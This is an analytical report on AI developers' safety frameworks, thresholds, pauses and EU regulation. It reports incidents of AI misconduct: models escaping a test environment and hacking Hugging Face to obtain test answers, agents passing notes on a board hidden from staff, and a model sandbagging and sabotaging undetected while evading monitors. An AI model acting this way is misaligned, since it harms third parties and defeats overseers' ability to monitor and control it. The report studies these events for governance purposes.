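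Fist and colleagues would also let companies decide what they publish about automating their own research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR's redacted assessment appeared. Voluntary disclosure may work for general trends, but companies have strong commercial reasons to withhold the details that would show whether their research is becoming dangerous.

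## What do AI developers promise to do at each level?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that sets out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. All three promise stronger safeguards at higher levels. They differ on whether those safeguards must be in place during training or only before release, and on how far a company may relax them when a rival has weaker ones. The companies can change these documents at any time. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July.

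### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Preparedness Framework of OpenAI and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cover overlapping sets of dangers:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025, with later additions | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
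| Main thresholds | One for each danger, and two for weapons: significant help to people with basic technical training, and a substitute for the rare experts who could design new weapons | High: the model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. Critical: it opens a new one | Critical: the model has the minimum abilities needed to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. Tracked: it poses a significant risk at a lower level of ability |
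| Safeguards | At least the present protections against misuse and theft, plus monitoring and published risk assessments | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and strong security | Security for the weights, and measures that bring the remaining risk to an "acceptable level" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance function |
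| Before release | Published risk analysis for internal models that pose significantly greater risks | Security from High, and all safeguards from Critical | Security for the weights, and other safeguards only for some internal uses |

Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, and now relies on usage rules and monitoring. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model dangerous only for its hacking skills could trigger the strictest safeguards under OpenAI's framework and none under Anthropic's.

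Google DeepMind added its lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, in April 2026. They cover weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, including a model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

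Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before it gets to a critical level. If a model reaches one but still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the threshold. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but a company in a hurry to release a model could also move the threshold to dismiss a real warning.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has the deciding say in ordinary cases. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without its advice, but the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and the two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

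Nine other companies, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, had published similar policies when METR compared them in 2025. METR's list included companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. Meta's framework calls for stopping development at critical risk. The companies borrow from one another. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework in deciding which dangers to track, and its reports on models' abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

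### Safeguards before release

When a Google DeepMind model reaches a misuse level, such as the one for cyberattacks, the company must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model, but not before using it internally or developing it further. For automated research and misalignment, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use, but not further development. Google DeepMind says it also applies safeguards during training, but security for the weights is the only one it makes a condition for continuing.

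OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before the company had released them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that applies only once a model has reached a level gives no protection if the developer wrongly believes the model is still below it.

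OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring to earlier stages. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

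OpenAI's framework also contains the clearest promise to stop development. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it decides when development can resume.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra reached that level in cybersecurity while the April 2025 version was still in force. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework but does not appear to have published a new version by early December. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, instead outlines separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

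In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI both described the safeguards Astra needed and judged them sufficient. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

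These are large improvements, and other protections apply if the model fails to refuse. But the framework set no passing score, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI already had a standard that 91.5 percent met or adopted that score as the standard afterward. A published target would have let them check the decision and made it harder for OpenAI to settle for whatever score its engineers had reached by the release date.

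OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written for legal compliance, applies mainly to released models. It sorts dangers into three tiers, and its top cyber tier closely matches the Critical threshold. It counts a harm as severe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower bar than the one in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI also has tiers for loss of control, most of which it calls exploratory. In the middle tier, a model can do complex work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade several kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the top tier, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. These tiers would be hard for a developer to apply, because the abilities they describe would also help a model hide that it had reached them.

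### How Anthropic's policy works now

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, originally described both models and the safeguards they required. Since October 2024 the term has referred only to safeguards. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4. They include classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. They also include access controls, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security against theft.

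Anthropic once promised to define the tests for each new AI Safety Level (ASL) before its models reached it, but dropped that promise in March 2025. Since February 2026 it has used ASLs only for protections already in place. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, so it now specifies what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

This change makes compliance harder to check. An auditor can confirm that a listed control exists, even if it is the wrong control, but people can disagree about whether an argument is strong, as Anthropic acknowledges. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Until third parties take on that role, Anthropic mostly judges its own arguments.

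The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do, whatever its rivals do, from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company made this change because it feared that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in the lead. The two columns are furthest apart for the more serious dangers:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
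| Help with new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
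| Automated research | More ambitious security, monitoring and alignment work | Strong arguments that cover state-backed attackers, malicious employees and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for misaligned AI. It makes no such prediction for new weapons, and for automated research it says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. The gap between what it recommends and what it promises could be large for security. Its recommendations for new weapons and automated research would probably both require Security Level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation, which means protection against most operations by leading state hackers. For new weapons, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whose security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders.

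Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It publicly grades its progress but does not treat the goals as firm commitments. Under its policy, the company will try to avoid weakening a goal simply because it cannot meet it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two goals, including launching several ambitious security projects, and it set more detailed goals for those projects. A launch is easy to verify, but it is weak evidence that a model has become harder to steal.

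Anthropic's firmest commitments concern procedure. In each Risk Report, it must discuss whether it has crossed its thresholds and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. It must share the full text with at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

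Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Because Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, it can determine whether the first condition applies. In August it concluded that its models had not crossed it, so METR's review of the section on automated research went beyond what the policy required. An earlier trigger for outside review would be better, because a second opinion is most useful when the decision is close.

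### The threshold for automated AI research

In February 2026, Anthropic's test was whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean either that AI models improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April, the company clarified that it meant model improvement.

The July version sets out two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is for AI progress to become twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. This second route also requires that automation be a plausible major cause and that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

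Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computation and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these gains equal a 9-fold (3 × 3) increase in computation. Two normal years amount to an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase, so progress has doubled if developers achieve that in one year.

If computation still grows only threefold, algorithms have to provide the remaining factor of 81 / 3 = 27, or 3³, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year. In general, if computation and algorithms normally contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress must become 2s − 1 times as fast to make total progress s times as fast. OpenAI's fivefold threshold would then require algorithmic progress to become nine times as fast. Researchers' productivity might have to rise even more, because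 doubling research effort does not necessarily double the results.

The July revision also settled a case that the earlier wording left open. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, but AI tools keep it constant. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress might continue at the same rate. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement. Such a company would still depend heavily on AI systems that could sabotage its research, so it would have to rely on the separate threshold for misaligned AI to catch that danger.

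The three companies attach very different actions to their thresholds:

| Company and level | Threshold | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full replacement of its researchers, or doubled progress | The company's own plan, and a delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, High | The equivalent of a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher, compared with 2024 | Strong security |
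| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Faster progress, without a number | Safeguards before release or high-risk internal use, with development free to continue if the weights are secure |

Anthropic's plan includes centralised logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also includes systematic alignment tests, some of which examine the model's internal workings, and Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. These measures would make sabotage easier to detect, but they don't limit how fast the models improve.

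OpenAI's halt would limit the speed, but it would come later. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls the fivefold threshold too permissive and impossible to measure. OpenAI has not defined a generation of improvement or said how many months count as "several". The essay also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked danger in the GPT-5.5 report for which OpenAI used no outside evaluators.

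The essay proposes a halt once models have a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take people two months, as measured by METR and judged by an independent body. Outsiders could check this threshold more easily, but it measures skill at individual tasks. A model could reach it without greatly speeding up a company that lacks the computing power to try the model's ideas. The threshold would work better as an early trigger for outside review than as the sole condition for a halt.

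Google DeepMind addresses part of the measurement problem by treating its own rate of progress as evidence alongside test results, because it expects no outsider to work harder than it does on using AI for AI research. This evidence relates more directly to the danger than a benchmark does, but only the company can see most of it. Anthropic suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements. That would help all three companies, because a developer is more likely to admit reaching a level if the admission does not force it to stop.

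### When a rival has weaker safeguards

All three frameworks let a company take its rivals' models into account. OpenAI's formal clause, described earlier, has the strictest conditions. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must also rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the new framework, and contrasted the clause with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk.

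OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce this comparison publicly, so a rival's poor safeguards could influence a release without OpenAI invoking the formal clause.

Google DeepMind makes the same comparison when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the added risk from releasing its own model to be probably low. It can also judge its security adequate if similar models have the same level of security, whereas OpenAI's clause requires stronger safeguards than the rival's.

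An example with invented numbers illustrates the case for such clauses. Suppose a model without safeguards would lead to ten successful attacks a year. If a rival has already released one, most attackers will use it, and a second may add only one more attack a year. Safeguards that stop 90 percent of the second model's misuse would then prevent 0.9 attacks a year instead of 9, while wrongly refusing just as many legitimate requests. Strict safeguards could even do harm if they drove customers to the careless rival and helped fund its next model.

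But suppose both models are unprotected and together lead to 11 attacks a year. Each company can truthfully say that fixing its own model would prevent only one attack, although fixing both would prevent nearly all. But if one company adds safeguards or a government takes its model off the market, attackers will move to the other model, which will then account for ten attacks a year. OpenAI's clause does not require the company to restore its safeguards when this happens.

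A clause like this is defensible as an exception if it has an end date and requires the developer to restore its safeguards. Without those limits, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone else. OpenAI's condition prevents its safeguards from becoming weaker than that developer's, but would allow them to be only slightly stronger.

Anthropic's clause has stronger procedures. If the company thinks AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, and partly justifies going ahead by comparing itself with rivals, it must publish an analysis of the competition and the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. These rules make the reasoning visible and give people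 other than the chief executive a chance to reject it, but they set no minimum level of protection.

Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors too, and apply only to models past the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases as well.

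## Have developers slowed or stopped when a threshold came near?

When a model has come near a threshold, developers have usually added safeguards and carried on rather than slowing down. The clearest case of a slowdown came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused any development over safety. Anthropic had made the best-known promise to pause, but withdrew it in February 2026.

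### The first precautions

Anthropic started work on its ASL-3 protections before it had a model that needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic's newest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but that the next ones might. Until then, Anthropic had released all its models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and guarding the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

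In May 2025 Anthropic could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its weapons threshold, so it applied ASL-3 safeguards and released the model. Because the company had prepared early, this uncertainty did not have to delay the launch. Anthropic later described the cost to the company as reasonable but gave no figure.

OpenAI prepared in a similar way. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and tighter security. A month later it released ChatGPT agent with the High safeguards switched on. OpenAI has not published what those safeguards cost.

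These were fairly easy tests of an if-then commitment because neither company had to choose between following its rule and releasing its product. Both knew which safeguards they needed and could build them in time, and a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons inconveniences few paying customers.

### A disputed safeguard

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model internally at large scale. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reports that safety experts accused OpenAI of omitting these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

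The wording gives each side some support. OpenAI's description of the risk mentions hacking skill "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but its list of required safeguards contains no such condition. Under OpenAI's reading, whether it had to apply the safeguard depended on its own judgement about autonomy. A developer can therefore openly declare that a model has reached a level and still avoid some of that level's requirements.

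### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces what happened to that promise.

Anthropic's policy had an exception from the start. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. The second version broadened this exception, which sat in a footnote, to cover ordinary careless competitors. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without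 equivalent protections. It would then have to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the promise. Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the promise, because the escape clause already let it continue in that situation. A second argument explains the decision better. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it, and ambiguous test results made that easier. Using the escape clause would have created another bad incentive, because Anthropic would have had to argue that its models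 added little risk, whether or not this was true.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher standards. It cited a RAND report that found that protecting model weights against the top-priority operations of the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

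The argument about incentives would count against any rule that penalises a company for its own findings. Another remedy is to let an outside body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. That would keep the pause and remove much of the company's temptation to decide that its model hasn't. Anthropic said in February that no well-established organisations existed to do broad outside reviews. By October a METR team was working inside the company, but it had no power to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

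The revision also raised a threshold. Under the old policy, Anthropic's next level for automated research began when a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy set the threshold at doubled progress and changed the affirmative case from a requirement to a recommendation for the industry.

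Williams and Freund describe a deeper change. Anthropic used to plan for strict future safeguards by default, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. Its default is now weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if others do so too or if it has a clear lead. They also find it unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to keep its remaining promises.

Critics saw this as a broken promise. Many people had understood the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. That reading was natural, and a May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, described the core of such policies as a commitment not to release a model judged too risky until the company had taken sufficient measures. Anthropic could point to the escape clause and to its right to revise the policy,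 so it may not have broken its written rules. But people valued the promise because they expected Anthropic to keep it when doing so became difficult, and Anthropic withdrew it before that happened.

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively. They thought a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that justifies a release despite finding the risk unacceptably high. They became more positive on closer reading, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred that Anthropic be honest about this than make a commitment it wouldn't keep. Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place, and it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could introduce them at a similar cost.

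They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval for models above a certain capability. They argued that, by its own logic, Anthropic should also push harder for regulation, since only common rules would solve the collective-action problem. They feared other companies would copy the weaker promises without the added openness.

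### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, less than three months after dropping the promise, Anthropic held back its strongest model, mainly because of its hacking skills, which the company's policy did not cover. Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model's safety documentation without putting the model on sale.

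Anthropic instead gave access to a group of partners, including Amazon Web Services, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could use the model to strengthen their software before attackers had anything similar. The evidence for concern was solid but not uniform. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

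The restriction delayed general access to this class of model by about two months. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reports that Fable 5 launched for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic took the same approach with the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes as one model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to a Claude Opus model. Mythos 5.1 relaxes those limits for vetted defenders and researchers.

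Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, though it has not said how much revenue it lost. The episode shows that a developer can act on a danger its framework does not cover. But the decision was voluntary, so outsiders cannot rely on a similar one next time. It also delayed only the release and did not require Anthropic to slow the development of later models.

### The Hugging Face incident

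On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and the other was a stronger research prototype. To measure the models' maximum hacking ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses for customers. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in to get them. They also got into four accounts on other services.

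Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta are ...* that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Forlini adds that OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes for months on a message board that the company's employees didn't know about. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes its customer safeguards would have prevented the attack. That is little comfort, because a developer has to remove such safeguards to find out how dangerous a model is.

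Several outside experts thought the models had reached the Critical level. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can do so in either of two ways:

- It finds unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected real systems and builds working attacks on them, without human help.
- It devises and carries out a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Nolan that the internal model appeared to meet the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed, based on a "plain reading", but said this could be disputed because the flaws might not have been of the most severe kind. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

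Johnston's doubt concerns only the first route. Under the second, it would be enough that the models had worked out their own way into a well-protected company while pursuing a test score. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the target was protected well enough or the strategy was new, since the framework does not define either term precisely, but on the public facts the experts had the stronger case.

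OpenAI had promised to halt further development if a model was rated Critical. It did not tell Fortune whether the models had reached that level, but promised a review. It did deactivate and encrypt the prototype and restrict researchers' access to it. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload what could safely resume.

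OpenAI first designated a model Critical six weeks after the disclosure. That model, Astra, had taken no part in the attack. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, and it never designated the prototype Critical. It took strong measures against the prototype without publicly deciding whether its own rule required them. Johnston also returned to the February dispute and asked where the safeguards against misalignment were, since models that had operated by themselves for days clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had found lacking in GPT-5.3-Codex.

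Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI lost control of a test, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. In October, Anthropic announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

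### Astra and the two-week pause

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios wrote that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing its own model over cyber concerns.

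The evidence grew stronger over the next few weeks. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws. It might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI made another test from 20 serious flaws published more recently. While working on them, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating.

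By then much of the slowdown was over. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release for two weeks. It had held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, but had continued smaller training runs and tests in the meantime. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after confirming the rating.

It is debatable whether this kept the promise to "halt further development", because some work on Astra continued throughout. OpenAI could answer that it had specified stricter controls immediately and paused only the work that did not meet them, which would satisfy the condition for ending a halt. But it had published no separate Critical standard that anyone could use to check this.

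It is also unclear how much of the pause was due to the threshold. OpenAI said the two weeks began with the Hugging Face incident, although it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. OpenAI might well have paused without any framework, because its models had just attacked another business. The threshold probably had more influence on what happened to Astra, because OpenAI announced a possible Critical rating before the model had caused any known harm.

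OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computation used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring adds 20 percent only to the computation it covers. If it covered 40 percent of a company's computation, for example, it would add 8 percent to the total (0.4 × 0.2). OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some of its customers' legitimate work, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity.

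OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so this safeguard had become less dependable by the time of the release. When testers told Astra to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. Those counts are somewhat weaker evidence than they look, because a model that hides misbehaviour better would also be flagged less often.

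### What the triggers led to

| Case | Main response | Known delay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stronger safeguards | None announced |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Stronger safeguards | None announced |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | A High rating, with one safeguard in dispute | Unclear |
| Anthropic's higher levels, February 2026 | A revised rule, without the promise to pause | None |
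| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A narrower release | About two months until general release of a similar model |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Withdrawal of the prototype and stronger safeguards | Research runs stopped until OpenAI cleared them |
| Astra, August 2026 | Stronger safeguards and a partial pause | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run |

Developers most often responded by strengthening safeguards, which they did in four of the seven cases, or five if GPT-5.3-Codex counts. They limited access in two, Mythos Preview and Astra's advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic revised its rule before reaching the rule's higher levels, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework once Astra approached Critical. OpenAI stopped work in two cases, when it withdrew a prototype it had never meant to sell and when it paused some training that it soon resumed. No developer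 in the seven cases abandoned a model it planned to release.

The list probably makes the frameworks look more effective than they are, because it contains only cases that became public. It would omit any case in which a company missed a dangerous ability or privately decided that a doubtful result fell below the threshold. Some of the strongest responses also weren't triggered by thresholds. Anthropic had no threshold that applied to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI withdrew its prototype after an actual attack.

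Astra is the best evidence that companies will sometimes admit to reaching a threshold that triggers a halt. OpenAI reported a possible Critical rating even though its rule required a halt at that level. But OpenAI could decide when the halt ended, and staying silent so soon after the Hugging Face attack would have been risky. A developer facing a year-long pause, with no recent scandal, would have much more reason to find that its model fell just short of the threshold.

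The US government caused a more complete stop than any company chose for a model already on the market. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, Nolan reports, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. The administration had published few rules, so developers knew even less in advance about what would trigger a stop than they did under their own frameworks.

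## What do governments require at each level of risk?

Governments have mostly let developers define the risk levels. The European Union, California and New York require the largest companies to explain how they identify dangerous capabilities and how they will respond to them, and to report what has gone wrong. Of the three, only the EU has given a regulator the power to have a frontier model withdrawn because of the danger it poses.

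### Uses and models in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts most AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, are legal if the provider manages the risks, documents the system and allows for human oversight. Chatbot providers have lighter duties and must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Most other uses carry no special duties.

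This way of sorting misses the dangers that frontier developers worry about most. A small program that ranks job applications is high-risk, while a general assistant that could help someone make a weapon might need only a notice that it is a machine. The Act therefore has a separate class for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold based on its abilities or number of users, which partly makes up for the weaknesses of compute thresholds.

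Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act has no higher class, so a model that barely passes 10²⁵ operations has the same legal status as one that can break into well-protected systems by itself. Any finer levels have to come from the developer.

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

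### The EU's Code of Practice

The Act sets no limit on acceptable systemic risk. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a procedure for setting one. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

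That chapter names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer defines risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one the model has not yet reached, so that there is always another tier to watch for. The developer then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards.

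A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then reassess the risks. As written, this is stricter than Google DeepMind's framework, which lets development continue as long as the weights are secure.

The weakness is that each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on this chapter, that any developer can copy. The framework includes a section on risk tiers, but METR warned that it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could fill in every section and still set its tiers too high.

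The Commission can challenge such a company. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it can demand documents and conduct its own evaluation of a model. If that evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can request stronger safeguards. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model where it considers this necessary and appropriate. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

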